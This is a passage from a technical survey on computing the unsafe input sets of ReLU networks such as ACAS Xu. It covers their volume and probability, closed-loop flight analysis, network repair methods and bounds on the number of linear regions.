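The regions that these conditions describe overlap, so one cannot add up their volumes to get the total. But the conditions are a much shorter explanation than the list of pieces, which also has to specify where each neuron is on. They are so short because the network's output equals the largest of 0, 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. A trained network seldom has such a simple form, and finding the shortest description of a union of polytopes is also hard.

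### Volume

A one-number summary of the unsafe set is the share of the input domain it covers, which in the worked example is an area of 1.25 out of 4, or 31.25%. To compute this share in general, a program divides each piece of the set into simplices, the higher-dimensional versions of triangles. A simplex in n dimensions has n + 1 vertices, and its volume is the absolute determinant of the n edge vectors from one vertex, divided by n!. For the triangle with corners (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1) and (0, 1), the edge vectors from the first corner are (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Their determinant is 0.5, so the area is 0.5/2! = 0.25.

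The program can then add up the volumes of the pieces, because they overlap only on their boundaries.

The method works well in five dimensions but not in fifty. The standard way to divide an n-dimensional cube produces n! simplices, or 120 for five inputs and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty. Other subdivisions need fewer simplices, but no known algorithm avoids the growth in their number. Computing the exact volume of a polytope from its inequalities is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

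Random sampling can estimate the unsafe share without computing the unsafe input set. One evaluates the network on n random inputs and counts the unsafe ones. If the true share is p, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, whatever the dimension. With 10,000 samples and p = 31.25%, this is less than half a percentage point, so computing all the pieces just to estimate a large unsafe share would be a waste of effort. The set is more useful when the share is tiny. Estimating a share of one in 100,000 with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about ten million samples, while the exact calculation does not become harder as a piece gets smaller. A later section covers approximations with guarantees.

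A percentage by volume also depends on the region it is measured against. For instance, if 10% of the small domain of property 2 is unsafe, the unsafe part is only 0.002% of all inputs.

The unsafe share of the domain also depends on the coordinates, though changing the units from feet to metres does not affect it, since that scales the volume of every piece and of the domain by the same factor. The networks describe the intruder's position by distance and angle, and equal steps in distance do not cover equal areas of sky. If all positions within half the maximum distance were unsafe, they would fill 50% of the domain by volume in the network's inputs but only 25% of the area around the ownship. This effect is small for property 2, because its distances run only from about 55,948 to 60,760 feet, but it can change the result considerably for a property that covers all distances.

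### Probability of failure

The volume share equals the probability of an unsafe input only if all inputs in the domain are equally likely. If the inputs have density p(x), the probability is the integral of p over the unsafe input set, which is the sum of the integrals over its pieces.

In the worked example, keep x₂ uniform and let the density of x₁ fall in a straight line from 1 at x₁ = −1 to 0 at x₁ = 1. Using the unsafe shares from the shaded projection, the probability of an unsafe input is

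∫₀^0.5 x₁ · (1 − x₁)/2 dx₁ + ∫_0.5^1 (1 − x₁)/2 dx₁ = 0.042 + 0.063 ≈ 10.4%.

If the density rises from 0 to 1 instead, the same calculation gives 52.1%. The network and its unsafe input set are the same in both cases, and the share by volume is still 31.25%.

Star sets suit this calculation because the coefficients of a star keep the same meaning throughout the network. One can attach a probability distribution to the coefficients at the input, run the exact algorithm as usual, and then compute the probability that the coefficients satisfy the final inequalities, without tracking how the distribution changes from layer to layer. A star with a distribution on its coefficients is called a probabilistic star, or ProbStar. For normally distributed inputs, finding the probability of each piece requires integrating the normal density over a polytope. This integral generally has no closed formula,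 so the program approximates it numerically, and the resulting probability is approximate even though the pieces are exact.

If the input domain cuts off part of the distribution, one also has to divide by the probability of the domain to get the probability that an input is unsafe given that it lies in the domain. Otherwise, the result is the probability that an input lies in the domain and is unsafe. For a domain as remote as that of property 2, the two probabilities can differ by orders of magnitude.

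Choosing the distribution is the hard part. For an aircraft, it would have to come from a model of how encounters begin and develop. The advisories change where the aircraft fly and therefore which inputs come next, so the distribution depends on the networks. After someone repairs a network, the old distribution may no longer apply, even if encounters begin the same way.

### The size of the violation

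An unsafe input can violate a property slightly or by a wide margin. Boetius and colleagues measure this with a satisfaction function, which is negative when an output violates the property and otherwise at least zero. For property 2, the function is the highest score among the advisories minus the COC score. As printed, the maximum includes COC, so the function could never be negative. The maximum has to be taken over the other four advisories only. They distinguish verifiers that stop at the first counterexample from those that search for the most-violating counterexample, the input with the lowest satisfaction value.

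The most-violating counterexample is easy to find from a complete unsafe input set. The scores are affine functions of the input on each piece of the set, so one linear program per piece finds the input where COC exceeds all the other scores by the largest margin. The most-violating counterexample is the one with the largest margin over all the pieces. Finding it for N₁,₂ would take 104 linear programs.

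The same scores also show how the unsafe area shrinks as the threshold rises. In the worked example, 31.25% of the inputs give outputs of at least 1, but only about 14% give outputs of at least 1.5. The largest output, 2, occurs along the whole right edge of the square, so there is no single worst input. In ACAS Xu, the scores rank the advisories, so a wide margin shows that a wrong advisory scores much better than the alternatives, but it does not show how close the two aircraft will come.

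### What an unsafe input means in flight

The properties concern one output of one network, but aviation rules apply to the whole aircraft. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) give the example of a rule that the probability of catastrophic failure must be below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Engineers normally break such a requirement down into a specification for each component. Clavière and colleagues argue that this does not work for a neural network, because its intended behaviour is usually described only by a set of examples. Properties such as those of ACAS Xu supply small parts of the missing specification.

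Property 2 forbids COC from having the worst of the five scores, but the system advises a turn whenever COC does not have the best. An input that ranks COC fourth leads to the same unnecessary turn as one that ranks it fifth, but only the second is a counterexample. To find all the unnecessary turns, one would have to define the unsafe outputs as those in which some other score is lower than COC's.

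One bad advisory is also not a collision. Clavière and colleagues model the controller as running once per second and count it as a collision when the intruder comes within 500 feet. With these figures, the bounds of each property show how much time there is to correct a mistake if both aircraft fly straight on:

| Property | Fastest or typical approach | Time until the aircraft are 500 feet apart |
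|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | at most 1,260 feet per second | at least 44 s |
| 3 | 1,940 to 2,400 feet per second, head-on | 0.4 to 0.7 s |
| 4 | 200 to 500 feet per second, from behind | 2 to 6.5 s |

In the domain of property 2, the system can issue more than 40 further advisories before a collision is possible, so a single wrong advisory has almost no effect unless the networks keep repeating it. In the domain of property 3, it is too late for any advisory to help. A strong turn of 3 degrees per second moves the ownship sideways by less than 15 feet in 0.7 seconds. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they come within 500 feet of each other whether or not the network satisfies the property. In the domain of property 4, which lies between these extremes, a missing turn could change the outcome.

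The effect of one wrong advisory depends on what follows it. Suppose an ownship flying at 700 feet per second should make a strong turn but flies straight for one second. Its heading is then 3 degrees off, which shifts it sideways by about 180 feet after five seconds. This could turn a narrow escape into a collision, but it would not matter if the aircraft had several thousand feet to spare.

To account for all of this, one has to analyse the networks and the aircraft together as a closed loop, in which each advisory changes the next input. Clavière and colleagues compute bounds on all the states that such a loop can reach. In their ACAS Xu model, the intruder appears 8,000 feet from the ownship and flies at a constant 600 feet per second on a fixed heading, while the ownship flies at 700 feet per second. At each step, the previous advisory determines which network runs, and the new advisory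 takes effect one second later.

None of the unsafe inputs described above can occur in this model. Properties 1 to 4 all require an ownship speed of at least 980 feet per second, and property 2 also requires a distance of more than 55,000 feet. Both aircraft are at the same altitude, so the time until loss of vertical separation is always zero, and the loop uses only the five networks N₁,₁ to N₅,₁, never N₂,₈ or N₁,₂. The unsafe inputs could still occur in real encounters where the aircraft are faster or at different altitudes.

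Restricting the analysis to reachable states also has the practical benefit of avoiding states that no encounter leads to. Clavière and colleagues criticise an earlier closed-loop analysis of ACAS Xu for exploring the entire state space. They also point out that it checked the aircraft only at separate instants, so it could miss a collision between those instants.

A closed loop can also fail without any unsafe input. If the two aircraft in the model start exactly head-on, they close at 1,300 feet per second. The ownship flies straight for the first second because the first advisory has not yet taken effect. Even if it then turns continuously at its maximum rate, the aircraft pass within about 485 feet, which counts as a collision. No change to the networks could prevent this, because the cause is the combination of sensor range, speed and maximum turn rate, which a property of a single network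 cannot express.

One can find which unsafe inputs can occur in the closed loop by intersecting the unsafe input set with the states that the loop reaches, but the two sets use different coordinates. Clavière and colleagues describe the intruder's position by x and y, while the networks receive a distance and an angle. An inequality on the distance is linear in the network's inputs but describes the inside or outside of a circle in x and y. The unsafe pieces are therefore no longer polytopes in the coordinates of the aircraft model, and a program has to enclose either the pieces or the reachable states in simpler shapes before intersecting them. If a piece and the reachable states do not intersect after this step, no trajectory of the model reaches the piece. If they do intersect, the piece may still be out of reach, and only a concrete trajectory that enters it can show that it is reachable.

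## Using the unsafe set to retrain or repair a network

Repair means changing a trained network so that it satisfies its safety properties while keeping its performance. The unsafe input set shows which inputs need new outputs, but not what those outputs should be. A repair method therefore has to choose the new outputs and find weights that produce them without making the outputs for other inputs worse.

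### The repair loop

Yang and colleagues designed their pruned search for this purpose. In their 2021 preprint, each round of repair has six steps:

1. Compute every unsafe piece of the current network, for all its safety properties.
2. Stop if there are no unsafe pieces and the network's performance is above a chosen threshold.
3. List the vertices of the unsafe pieces and the network's output at each one.
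4. Replace each of these outputs with a nearby safe one.
5. Add the vertices and their corrected outputs to the training data.
6. Retrain the network on the enlarged data and return to step 1.

(The printed pseudocode analyses the original network in every round instead of the retrained one. The loop would then never stop, so this must be a slip.)

For step 4, let y be an unsafe output and Δy the shortest vector from y to the boundary of the unsafe region. The corrected output is

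ŷ = y + (1 + α)Δy,

where α is a small positive number that carries ŷ just past the boundary. ACAS Xu property 2, for example, forbids COC from having the highest score, so the nearest boundary is where COC ties with the second-highest score. If COC scores 1.0 and the runner-up 0.8, the correction moves both to about 0.9, with COC slightly lower. The other three scores stay the same. The lowest score wins in ACAS Xu, and it belongs to one of those three, so the aircraft receives the same turn advisory as before. A repair of property 2 can therefore succeed without changing a single advisory.

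The preprint states the goal of retraining as

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max{L(f_θ(x), ŷ) : x ∈ Bᵢ} + Σⱼ L(f_θ(xⱼ), yⱼ).

θ stands for the weights and biases, L measures the error, and Bᵢ is the unsafe input set of property i. The first sum covers the worst unsafe input for each property, and the second covers the original training data. In practice, the program trains on all the vertices, because Yang and colleagues argue that the worst input is always one of them.

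In the earlier worked example, the network computes y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), outputs of 1 or more are unsafe, and the unsafe pieces cover 31.25% of the input square. These pieces have six distinct vertices. At (1, 1) and (1, −1) the output is 2, so with α = 0.01 the corrected output is 2 − 1.01 = 0.99. Suppose the first round of retraining lowers both output weights from 1 to 0.6. The unsafe pieces then shrink to 9.0% of the square, and the next round starts from their new vertices. Once both weights are below 0.5, no output reaches 1 and the loop can stop. By then the safe outputs have also fallen by more than half, the kind of damage the second sum in the objective is meant to limit.

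At the other four vertices, the output is exactly 1. These points lie on the boundary of the unsafe region, so Δy is zero and the formula leaves the output at 1, which the property forbids. Such vertices are common because they appear wherever the boundary of the unsafe region cuts through a linear region. Adding a small step of fixed length would move these outputs too.

The preprint's program also adds the vertices of safe sets to the training data, with their outputs unchanged. This makes retraining less likely to change outputs that are already safe. However, collecting all these vertices would cancel the time savings from the pruned search.

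### Repairing HorizontalCAS and a rocket lander

The preprint's first test is HorizontalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu with public code and training data. Yang and colleagues trained 45 networks, all with an accuracy above 94%, and found that 11 of them violated at least one of three properties. The loop repaired all 11 without breaking any property they had already satisfied. Nine of the repairs each took less than a minute and two or three rounds. The other two, on N₂,₆ and N₁,₇, took 11 and 14 rounds and almost 90% of the total time, which was about half an hour.

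Accuracy rose on ten of the networks, by up to 2.25 percentage points, and fell by 0.31 points on the other. The gains may not come from the corrected outputs, because every round also continues training on the original data.

All three properties define an output as unsafe when COC has the lowest of the five scores. This cannot be right for all three, because COC is good advice in the first property, where the intruder is distant, and bad advice in the other two, where the intruder is close and straight ahead. According to the preprint, the system issues the advisory with the highest score. Under that rule, the last two properties are wrong, because the network should rank COC last in those encounters. If the system issued the advisory with the lowest score instead, the first property would be wrong. A repair proves only that the network satisfies the properties as written.

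The second test is the simulated rocket lander, whose controller learns by trying actions and receiving rewards (reinforcement learning). The two properties require that the controller not push the rocket further over when it is already tilting. There is no table of correct actions to train on, so Yang and colleagues replace the correction formula with a penalty. They start a simulated landing from each vertex of the unsafe pieces and give the controller a reward of −30, about the lowest in its earlier training, whenever it takes an unsafe action.

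The controller's last step is tanh, which is not piecewise linear. The program can analyse the network without this step because tanh preserves the sign of its input and the properties depend only on the signs of two outputs. Some of the nine inputs have no natural limits, so the program takes their ranges from the states that the original controller visited in training. The final proof covers only those ranges.

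The loop repaired three unsafe controllers in all 15 runs, five per controller, taking two to six rounds and 5 to 44 minutes. The average reward rose in 11 runs, by up to 8.8%, and fell in four, by up to 16.5%. The stopping threshold allowed a fall of 20%. Fixing one property sometimes broke the other, which never happened with HorizontalCAS. According to the preprint, this is probably because the lander's two input domains are close together and require opposite actions, while the HorizontalCAS domains are far apart.

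### Repairing ACAS Xu

In the 2022 conference version of the paper, Yang and colleagues train directly on the distance between the unsafe outputs and the safe ones. The quantity to minimise is

λ · L_unsafe + (1 − λ) · L_data.

L_unsafe is the distance from the network's output to the nearest safe output, summed over all vertices of all unsafe pieces. L_data is the error on the training data. With λ = 1, the repair needs no training data. The paper calls the versions with λ < 1 minimal repair and defines this as the smallest change in the weights, but L_data measures a change in the outputs. The two can differ widely, because a small change to one weight can affect outputs across the whole input space.

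Neighbouring pieces share vertices, and L_unsafe includes a shared vertex once for each piece that contains it. An unsafe area that the network divides into many small pieces therefore has more influence on training than an equally large area in one piece.

The benchmark is the 35 ACAS Xu networks that violate at least one of their properties, probably the 34 that violate property 2 plus N₁,₉. Yang and colleagues compare the loop with ART (abstraction refinement-guided training), which trains a network with outer bounds on its outputs instead of exact sets. A refined version of ART computes tighter bounds.

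| Method | Networks repaired | Lowest accuracy | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 33 of 35 | 88.74% | 94.87% |
| ART with refinement | 35 of 35 | 90.38% | 96.23% |
| Repair loop, λ = 1 | 35 of 35 | 98.66% | 99.74% |
| Repair loop, λ < 1 | 35 of 35 | 99.38% | 99.83% |

The original ACAS Xu training data is not public, so accuracy here means agreement with the unrepaired network on 5,000 inputs drawn uniformly from the input space. On average, the loop without training data changed the advisory at 13 of these inputs, and ART changed it at about 256. The domain of property 2 is so small that on average only one test input falls inside it. The accuracy figures therefore measure side effects in regions where nothing needed repair.

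The comparison favours the λ < 1 version somewhat, because its figures show the best of six settings for each network, while ART ran with its default settings. But the λ = 1 version used one setting for all networks and still did much better than ART. On N₂,₁, ART also changed the reachable set for properties 3 and 4, which the network already satisfied, whereas the loop barely changed it.

On 33 of the networks, the loop took 65.5 seconds on average and ART took 71.4. The remaining two, N₁,₉ and N₂,₉, have properties with large input domains. The loop took about two hours for one and one hour for the other, while ART finished each in little more than a minute. In total, the loop took about 3.6 hours for all 35 networks and ART took about 42 minutes. Veritex includes the code for this repair loop.

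### Whether the vertices contain the worst case

The claim that the worst unsafe input is always a vertex is true for some unsafe regions and false for others. Suppose that the unsafe region is convex, with U = {y : aᵢ·y ≤ bᵢ for all i} and every aᵢ of length 1. The shortest way out of U leads through the nearest of its flat sides, so the distance from an unsafe output y to safety is

d(y) = minᵢ (bᵢ − aᵢ·y).

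The minimum of several affine functions is concave, so its maximum on a polytope can lie in the interior. For example, if the unsafe outputs are the interval from 0 to 2, the distance to safety is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle.

The error also stalls the retraining in this example. Suppose the network computes f(x) = x on the domain from −1 to 3. Its only unsafe piece is the interval from 0 to 2, and the outputs at both vertices are on the boundary. The correction formula leaves these outputs unchanged and L_unsafe is zero, so training on the vertices does not repair the network, although half the domain is unsafe. Pushing the two outputs slightly outwards would not help. A ReLU network is continuous, so if it outputs less than 0 at one input and more than 2 at another, some inputs between them must give unsafe outputs. A repair must move all the outputs to the same side of the unsafe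 interval.

The worst case for an ACAS Xu property can also lie in the interior of a piece. For example, an input t might run from 0 to 1 along a piece where COC scores 0, weak left 2t, strong right 2 − 2t, and the other two advisories 5. If the property forbids COC from having the lowest score, every point of the piece is unsafe. The distance to safety is the smaller of 2t and 2 − 2t, divided by √2, which is zero at both vertices and about 0.71 at t = 0.5.

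The claim holds if the unsafe region is a single half-space, as in property 1, because the distance is then affine on each piece. It also holds if the safe outputs form a convex set, because the distance to a convex set is a convex function, and a convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a vertex. But then the nearest safe output may be a corner of the safe set. For example, if both outputs must be at most 0, the nearest safe output to (1, 1) is (0, 0). Moving straight towards either boundary, as the correction formula does, would fix only one of the two outputs.

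If the unsafe region is convex, one linear program per piece finds the worst input, as it does for the most-violating counterexample. The program maximises s subject to s ≤ bᵢ − aᵢ·f(x) for every i, with x in the piece. In the example with t, this gives t = 0.5. Each piece of the set of unsafe outputs is convex, although the whole set may not be, which is why Yang and colleagues say the largest distance is hard to find. Adding these inputs to the vertices would include the worst case in the retraining, as the preprint claims to do.

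None of this affects the final proof of safety, because the loop stops only after a new analysis has found no unsafe pieces in the retrained network. A poor choice of training points can only slow the loop or prevent it from finishing.

### Why the loop may never finish

Retraining uses gradient descent, which may fail to fit the corrected outputs. Even if it succeeds, it changes the weights used for every input, so new unsafe pieces can appear elsewhere, as they did with the lander. There may also be no network of the given size that satisfies all the properties and performs above the threshold. The 2022 experiments therefore limit each repair to 100 rounds.

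Boetius and colleagues study whether a simpler loop, called counterexample-guided repair, terminates. In each round, a verifier returns one counterexample. The program then changes the weights so that the network satisfies the property at every counterexample found so far, while optimizing some measure of performance. If the loop ends, its result is optimal for that measure, at least compared with similar weights.

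Whether the repair ends can depend on which counterexample the verifier returns. In one of their examples, the model is f(x) = θ − x on the domain from 0 to 1, and its output must not be negative, so the right answer is θ = 1. The program chooses the θ closest to 0 that works for the counterexamples found so far. It starts at θ = 0, where every positive input is a counterexample. If the verifier returns x = 1/6, the program raises θ to 1/6. The next counterexamples are 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, approaching 1/2. θ rises to each in turn but never reaches 1/2, so the repair never ends. A verifier that always returns the most-violating counterexample gives x = 1 in the first round, which finishes the repair. This input is also one of the two vertices, 0 and 1, of the unsafe input set.

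Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop ends for linear regression models, linear classifiers and single ReLU neurons, provided that it uses the most-violating counterexamples and that linear inequalities define the property. The proof relies on the input domain having finitely many vertices, at least one of which is always a worst input. In a larger network, the worst input can lie anywhere in the domain and move whenever the weights change, so the proof does not apply. Boetius and colleagues also construct a network with an unbounded input domain for which the loop can run forever. Whether the loop always ends for ReLU networks with bounded input domains, such as those of ACAS Xu, remains an open question.

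For linear regression, the proof led to a better algorithm. The test models have a single input, so a model satisfies a property on the whole domain exactly when it satisfies it at both ends. The program can impose these two conditions from the start and find the best model in one step. On the stricter of two specifications, this gave a correct model in 72% of cases, and the other 28% have no solution. Two methods that add counterexamples one at a time gave a correct model in 58% and 30% of cases.

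### Fixing the linear regions during repair

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the problem of moving worst cases. Changing a weight in a ReLU network changes the affine function on each linear region and also shifts the boundaries between the regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these two effects by using two copies of the network. The first copy keeps its weights and determines which neurons are on. The second copy computes the output, but each of its neurons takes its on/off state from the first copy.

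Changing the weights of the second copy does not move the linear regions. If the changes are limited to one layer, the output at any fixed input is an affine function of those changes. If the allowed outputs also form a convex set, all the outputs of a linear region are allowed exactly when the outputs at its vertices are. A condition on infinitely many inputs therefore becomes a finite list of linear inequalities on the weight changes. The method solves a linear program and always terminates, either with the smallest change that satisfies the inequalities or with a proof that no change to that layer can.

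In one example, a network outputs −x for inputs from 0 to 1 and −1 for inputs from 1 to 2. For inputs from 0.5 to 1.5, its output should be between −0.8 and −0.4. The relevant vertices are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, where the outputs are −0.5, −1 and −1. Lowering one weight of the second copy from 1 to 0.8 changes these outputs to −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7, and the outputs between these vertices are then correct too. The vertex at 1 has to satisfy the condition once for each of the two regions that meet there, because the repaired function, unlike that of an ordinary ReLU network, can jump at a boundary.

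Sotoudeh and Thakur compute linear regions only for one- and two-dimensional sets of inputs, such as the line between a clear image of a digit and a foggy version of it, which contains every intermediate amount of fog. On an ACAS Xu network, the repair could cover a two-dimensional slice of the five-dimensional input domain, but that slice has no volume in the domain, and the network could still be unsafe at inputs right next to the slice.

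Exact reachability analysis could supply the vertices in five dimensions. The linear program would need the vertices of every linear region in the domain, including the safe ones, because a weight change affects all the regions and could make a safe one unsafe. On N₁,₂, the domain of property 2 has 45,606 regions with at least six vertices each, which gives more than 270,000 conditions. The allowed outputs of property 2 are also not convex, since any of four advisories may outscore COC. One would have to choose in advance which advisory should outscore COC in each region.

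### One patch for each unsafe region

REASSURE, the method of Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, leaves the original network alone and adds a small patch network for each linear region that contains unsafe inputs. Let the region A be the set where aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ for i = 1, …, m. The patch uses a function that is 1 on A and drops to 0 just outside it:

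g(x) = ReLU(Σᵢ s(bᵢ − aᵢ·x) − m + 1), with s(t) = ReLU(γt + 1) − ReLU(γt).

The function s(t) is 1 when t ≥ 0 and falls linearly to 0 as t decreases from 0 to −1/γ. Inside A, all m terms are 1, so g is 1. If an input violates one of the inequalities by 1/γ or more, that term is 0, so g is 0. A larger γ makes the transition narrower.

A linear program then finds the affine function p with the smallest maximum size on A for which f + p is always an allowed output. As in the method of Sotoudeh and Thakur, the allowed outputs must form a convex set. The program adds

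ReLU(p(x) + K g(x) − K) − ReLU(−p(x) + K g(x) − K)

to the network's output, where K is at least as large as |p(x)| anywhere in the input space. This expression equals p(x) where g = 1 and 0 where g = 0. The result is still a continuous ReLU network. Fu and Li prove that a suitable patch always exists and that, for large enough γ, it does not make a neighbouring correct region incorrect.

The paper's running example is the network y = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) on the unit square, with allowed outputs from 0 to 2. The only region with unsafe inputs is the one where both neurons are on and y = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. Its largest output is 3, at (1, 1). The paper's patch, p = −x₁/2 − x₂/2, lowers this output to 2, but it also lowers the output at the region's corner (0.2, 0.4) from 0 to −0.3, which is not allowed. A correct patch is p = 0.5 − 0.5x₁ − x₂. It changes the output to 2.5x₁ − 0.5,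 which ranges from 0 to 2 on this region, and like the published patch it never changes an output by more than 1.

Either patch alters the whole region, although only about 30% of it is unsafe. The unsafe piece is the triangle with corners (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2/3, 1). Applied only on this triangle, the patch 3 − 3x₁ − x₂ would lower every output there to exactly 2. The patch is zero along the edge that the triangle shares with the rest of the region, so the output would not jump there. Knowing the exact unsafe piece therefore allows a smaller repair.

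Fu and Li compared their method, REASSURE, with that of Sotoudeh and Thakur on a collision-avoidance network with three inputs and 125 neurons. They listed all the linear regions in the domain of one property and found 87 with unsafe inputs. Both methods repaired all 87, but accuracy fell from 97.9% to 85.6% with Sotoudeh and Thakur's method and to 97.8% with REASSURE. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method took 26 seconds, nearly all of it spent listing vertices, and REASSURE took 2.5 seconds. When Fu and Li repaired only 20 or 50 of the regions, Sotoudeh and Thakur's method broke 8% of the correct regions for a mirror-image property, while REASSURE broke none.

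Each patch adds about 66 parameters, so 87 patches add some 5,700 to a network that had about 3,000. An ACAS Xu network with thousands of unsafe regions would grow far more. REASSURE guarantees correct outputs only on the regions it patches, so proving that the network satisfies a property on its whole domain requires the complete list of regions with unsafe inputs.

### Is the complete set worth computing?

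Methods that retrain the whole network have less need for the complete set. Only the last round requires a proof that no counterexample remains, and any complete verifier can provide it. In earlier rounds, a few counterexamples may be enough to improve the network.

Boetius and colleagues repaired 34 ACAS Xu networks and an image classifier, among others, with two versions of the same verifier. One stopped at the first counterexample, and the other searched for the most-violating one. The second version usually needed fewer rounds of repair, but the first was faster overall in most cases, even though in theory its repair loop may never end. For the image classifier, they also tried a quick search that can find counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist, and used the verifier once the search failed. The quick search found counterexamples about ten times as fast as the verifier. Computing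 the complete unsafe set also requires searching the whole domain in every round, so it would have to save many rounds to make up for the extra time.

The complete set could still lead to better repairs, if not faster ones. The higher accuracy of Yang and colleagues' loop compared with ART suggests this, as does ART's improvement with tighter bounds. But the two methods differ in how they train the network. A fairer test would run the same loop twice, once with the vertices of all the unsafe pieces and once with an equal number of sampled counterexamples, and compare the accuracy of the repaired networks.

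How a method protects the other outputs may matter more than how many counterexamples it uses. Fu and Li corrected a classifier's outputs on 50 misclassified images. The classifier's test accuracy fell from 98.0% to 67.0% after training on these images alone, but rose to 98.7% after retraining on both the images and the original data.

Recent work on provable repair also avoids exact sets. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents PROF, a method for repairing networks that treat people differently because of a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. PROF computes lower and upper bounds on the outputs for a set of inputs that should all receive the same decision, and trains the network until the bounds prove that they do. Across four datasets, the repaired networks were fair on at most 93.16% of the entire input space. The loop of Yang and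 colleagues covers the whole domain of a property, but in ACAS Xu that domain can be a tiny part of the input space.

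## How large the unsafe set can get and how hard it is to compute

The list of unsafe pieces may contain a single polytope, but even a small network can have an unsafe set whose list no computer could store. Four numbers describe the size of the problem:

- the 2ⁿ on/off patterns that are conceivable for n hidden neurons
- the linear regions, one for each pattern that some input in the domain produces
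- the unsafe pieces, one for each linear region that contains unsafe inputs
- the smallest number of convex sets whose union is the unsafe input set.

If the unsafe output region is convex, none of these numbers can exceed the one listed before it. For example, let f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 0.25) + ReLU(x − 0.75) on the domain from −1 to 1, and let outputs of 0.75 or more be unsafe. Three neurons have eight possible patterns, but only four occur because the neurons switch on in a fixed order as x increases. The output reaches 0.75 at x = 0.5, which gives two unsafe pieces, from 0.5 to 0.75 and from 0.75 to 1. Together they form one interval, so a single convex set is enough to describe the unsafe inputs.

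A trained network can have far fewer sets and unsafe pieces than conceivable activation patterns. N₁,₂ has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable patterns, but only 45,606 sets and 104 unsafe pieces. The running time of an exact program depends mainly on the number of linear regions, unless it can prune many of them early. Merging neighbouring pieces can shorten the final list, but never below the smallest number of convex sets that make up the unsafe set.

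### Bounds on the number of linear regions

In a network with one hidden layer and d inputs, each neuron switches along a hyperplane, which is a line if d = 2. Let r(n, d) be the largest number of regions with positive volume that n hyperplanes can create. The first n − 1 hyperplanes cut the last one into at most r(n − 1, d − 1) parts, and each part splits one existing region in two. This gives

r(n, d) = r(n − 1, d) + r(n − 1, d − 1),

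and the solution is

r(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n neurons. Three lines, for instance, divide the plane into at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions.

With 300 neurons and five inputs, the bound is about 2 × 10¹⁰, compared with 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ conceivable patterns. For a fixed number of inputs d, the bound grows roughly like nᵈ/d!, where n is the number of neurons, so doubling the neurons of a five-input network multiplies it by about 32. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons, the bound is 2ⁿ, and all the patterns can occur.

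The boundary of a neuron in a later layer can bend, so it can cross more regions than a hyperplane can. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) gives the example of a network with two inputs, three neurons in the first layer and one in the second. The first-layer neurons create seven regions. A fourth straight line would split at most four of them, making 11 regions, but the second-layer neuron's boundary is a closed ring that splits six of them, making 13.

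Applying the one-layer bound to each layer in turn gives a simple bound for deep networks. Within each region defined by the earlier layers, the inputs to the next layer's neurons are affine functions of the network's input, so n neurons can divide that region into at most r(n, d) parts. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, so the bound is r(50, 5)⁶ = 2,369,936⁶, or about 1.8 × 10³⁸.

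Trained networks can have far fewer regions than this limit. Gaines and Bi trained small networks on artificial clustering problems and listed all the regions of each network. The table compares the average number of regions in their networks with four inputs to the one-layer bound for the same total number of neurons.

| Hidden neurons | Layers | Average number of regions | One-layer bound |
|---|---|---|---|
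| 16 | 2 layers of 8 | 2,245 | 2,517 |
| 16 | 4 layers of 4 | 448 | 2,517 |
| 32 | 2 layers of 16 | 42,243 | 41,449 |
| 32 | 4 layers of 8 | 35,767 | 41,449 |
| 48 | 3 layers of 16 | about 223,000 | 213,053 |
| 64 | 4 layers of 16 | about 624,000 | 679,121 |

In these networks, depth greatly raised the theoretical maximum but hardly raised the actual number of regions. This fits Hanin and Rolnick's result that, under certain assumptions about random weights, the expected number grows like nᵈ/d!.

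The n in these bounds only has to include the neurons that switch somewhere in the input domain, so a narrow domain can have fewer than a hundred regions on a network with 300 neurons.

### An unsafe set that has no short list

For some networks, every list of convex sets that describes the unsafe inputs is exponentially long. The standard example uses the tent map,

T(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2),

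which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying T k times in a row gives a network with k hidden layers of two neurons each. Let the domain be the interval from 0 to 1, and let outputs of 1/2 or more be unsafe.

For k = 1, the unsafe inputs are the interval from 1/4 to 3/4. For k = 2, an input is unsafe if T(x) lies between 1/4 and 3/4, which happens from 1/8 to 3/8 and from 5/8 to 7/8. In general, adding a layer at the front replaces each unsafe interval [a, b] with two intervals, [a/2, b/2] and [1 − b/2, 1 − a/2]. These would meet only if b = 1, but the input 1 always gives the output 0, which is safe, so they stay separate. Each added layer therefore doubles the number of intervals, and k layers give 2ᵏ⁻¹ of them.

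A convex set on a line is an interval, so it cannot contain points from two separate unsafe intervals without including the safe points between them. Any list of convex sets that make up the unsafe set must therefore have at least 2ᵏ⁻¹ entries. For k = 10, a network with 20 neurons has about a million conceivable patterns, 1,024 linear regions, 1,024 unsafe pieces and 512 unsafe intervals. With 300 neurons, as in an ACAS Xu network, the number of intervals would be 2¹⁴⁹, or about 7 × 10⁴⁴. Just printing that list would take too long, so a faster algorithm would not help.

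A network with one input and only one hidden layer would need at least 1,023 neurons, instead of 20, to produce the same 512 intervals. Its output would have to cross 1/2 upwards 512 times and downwards 512 times, and each crossing needs its own linear piece. With n hidden neurons, such a network has at most n + 1 pieces.

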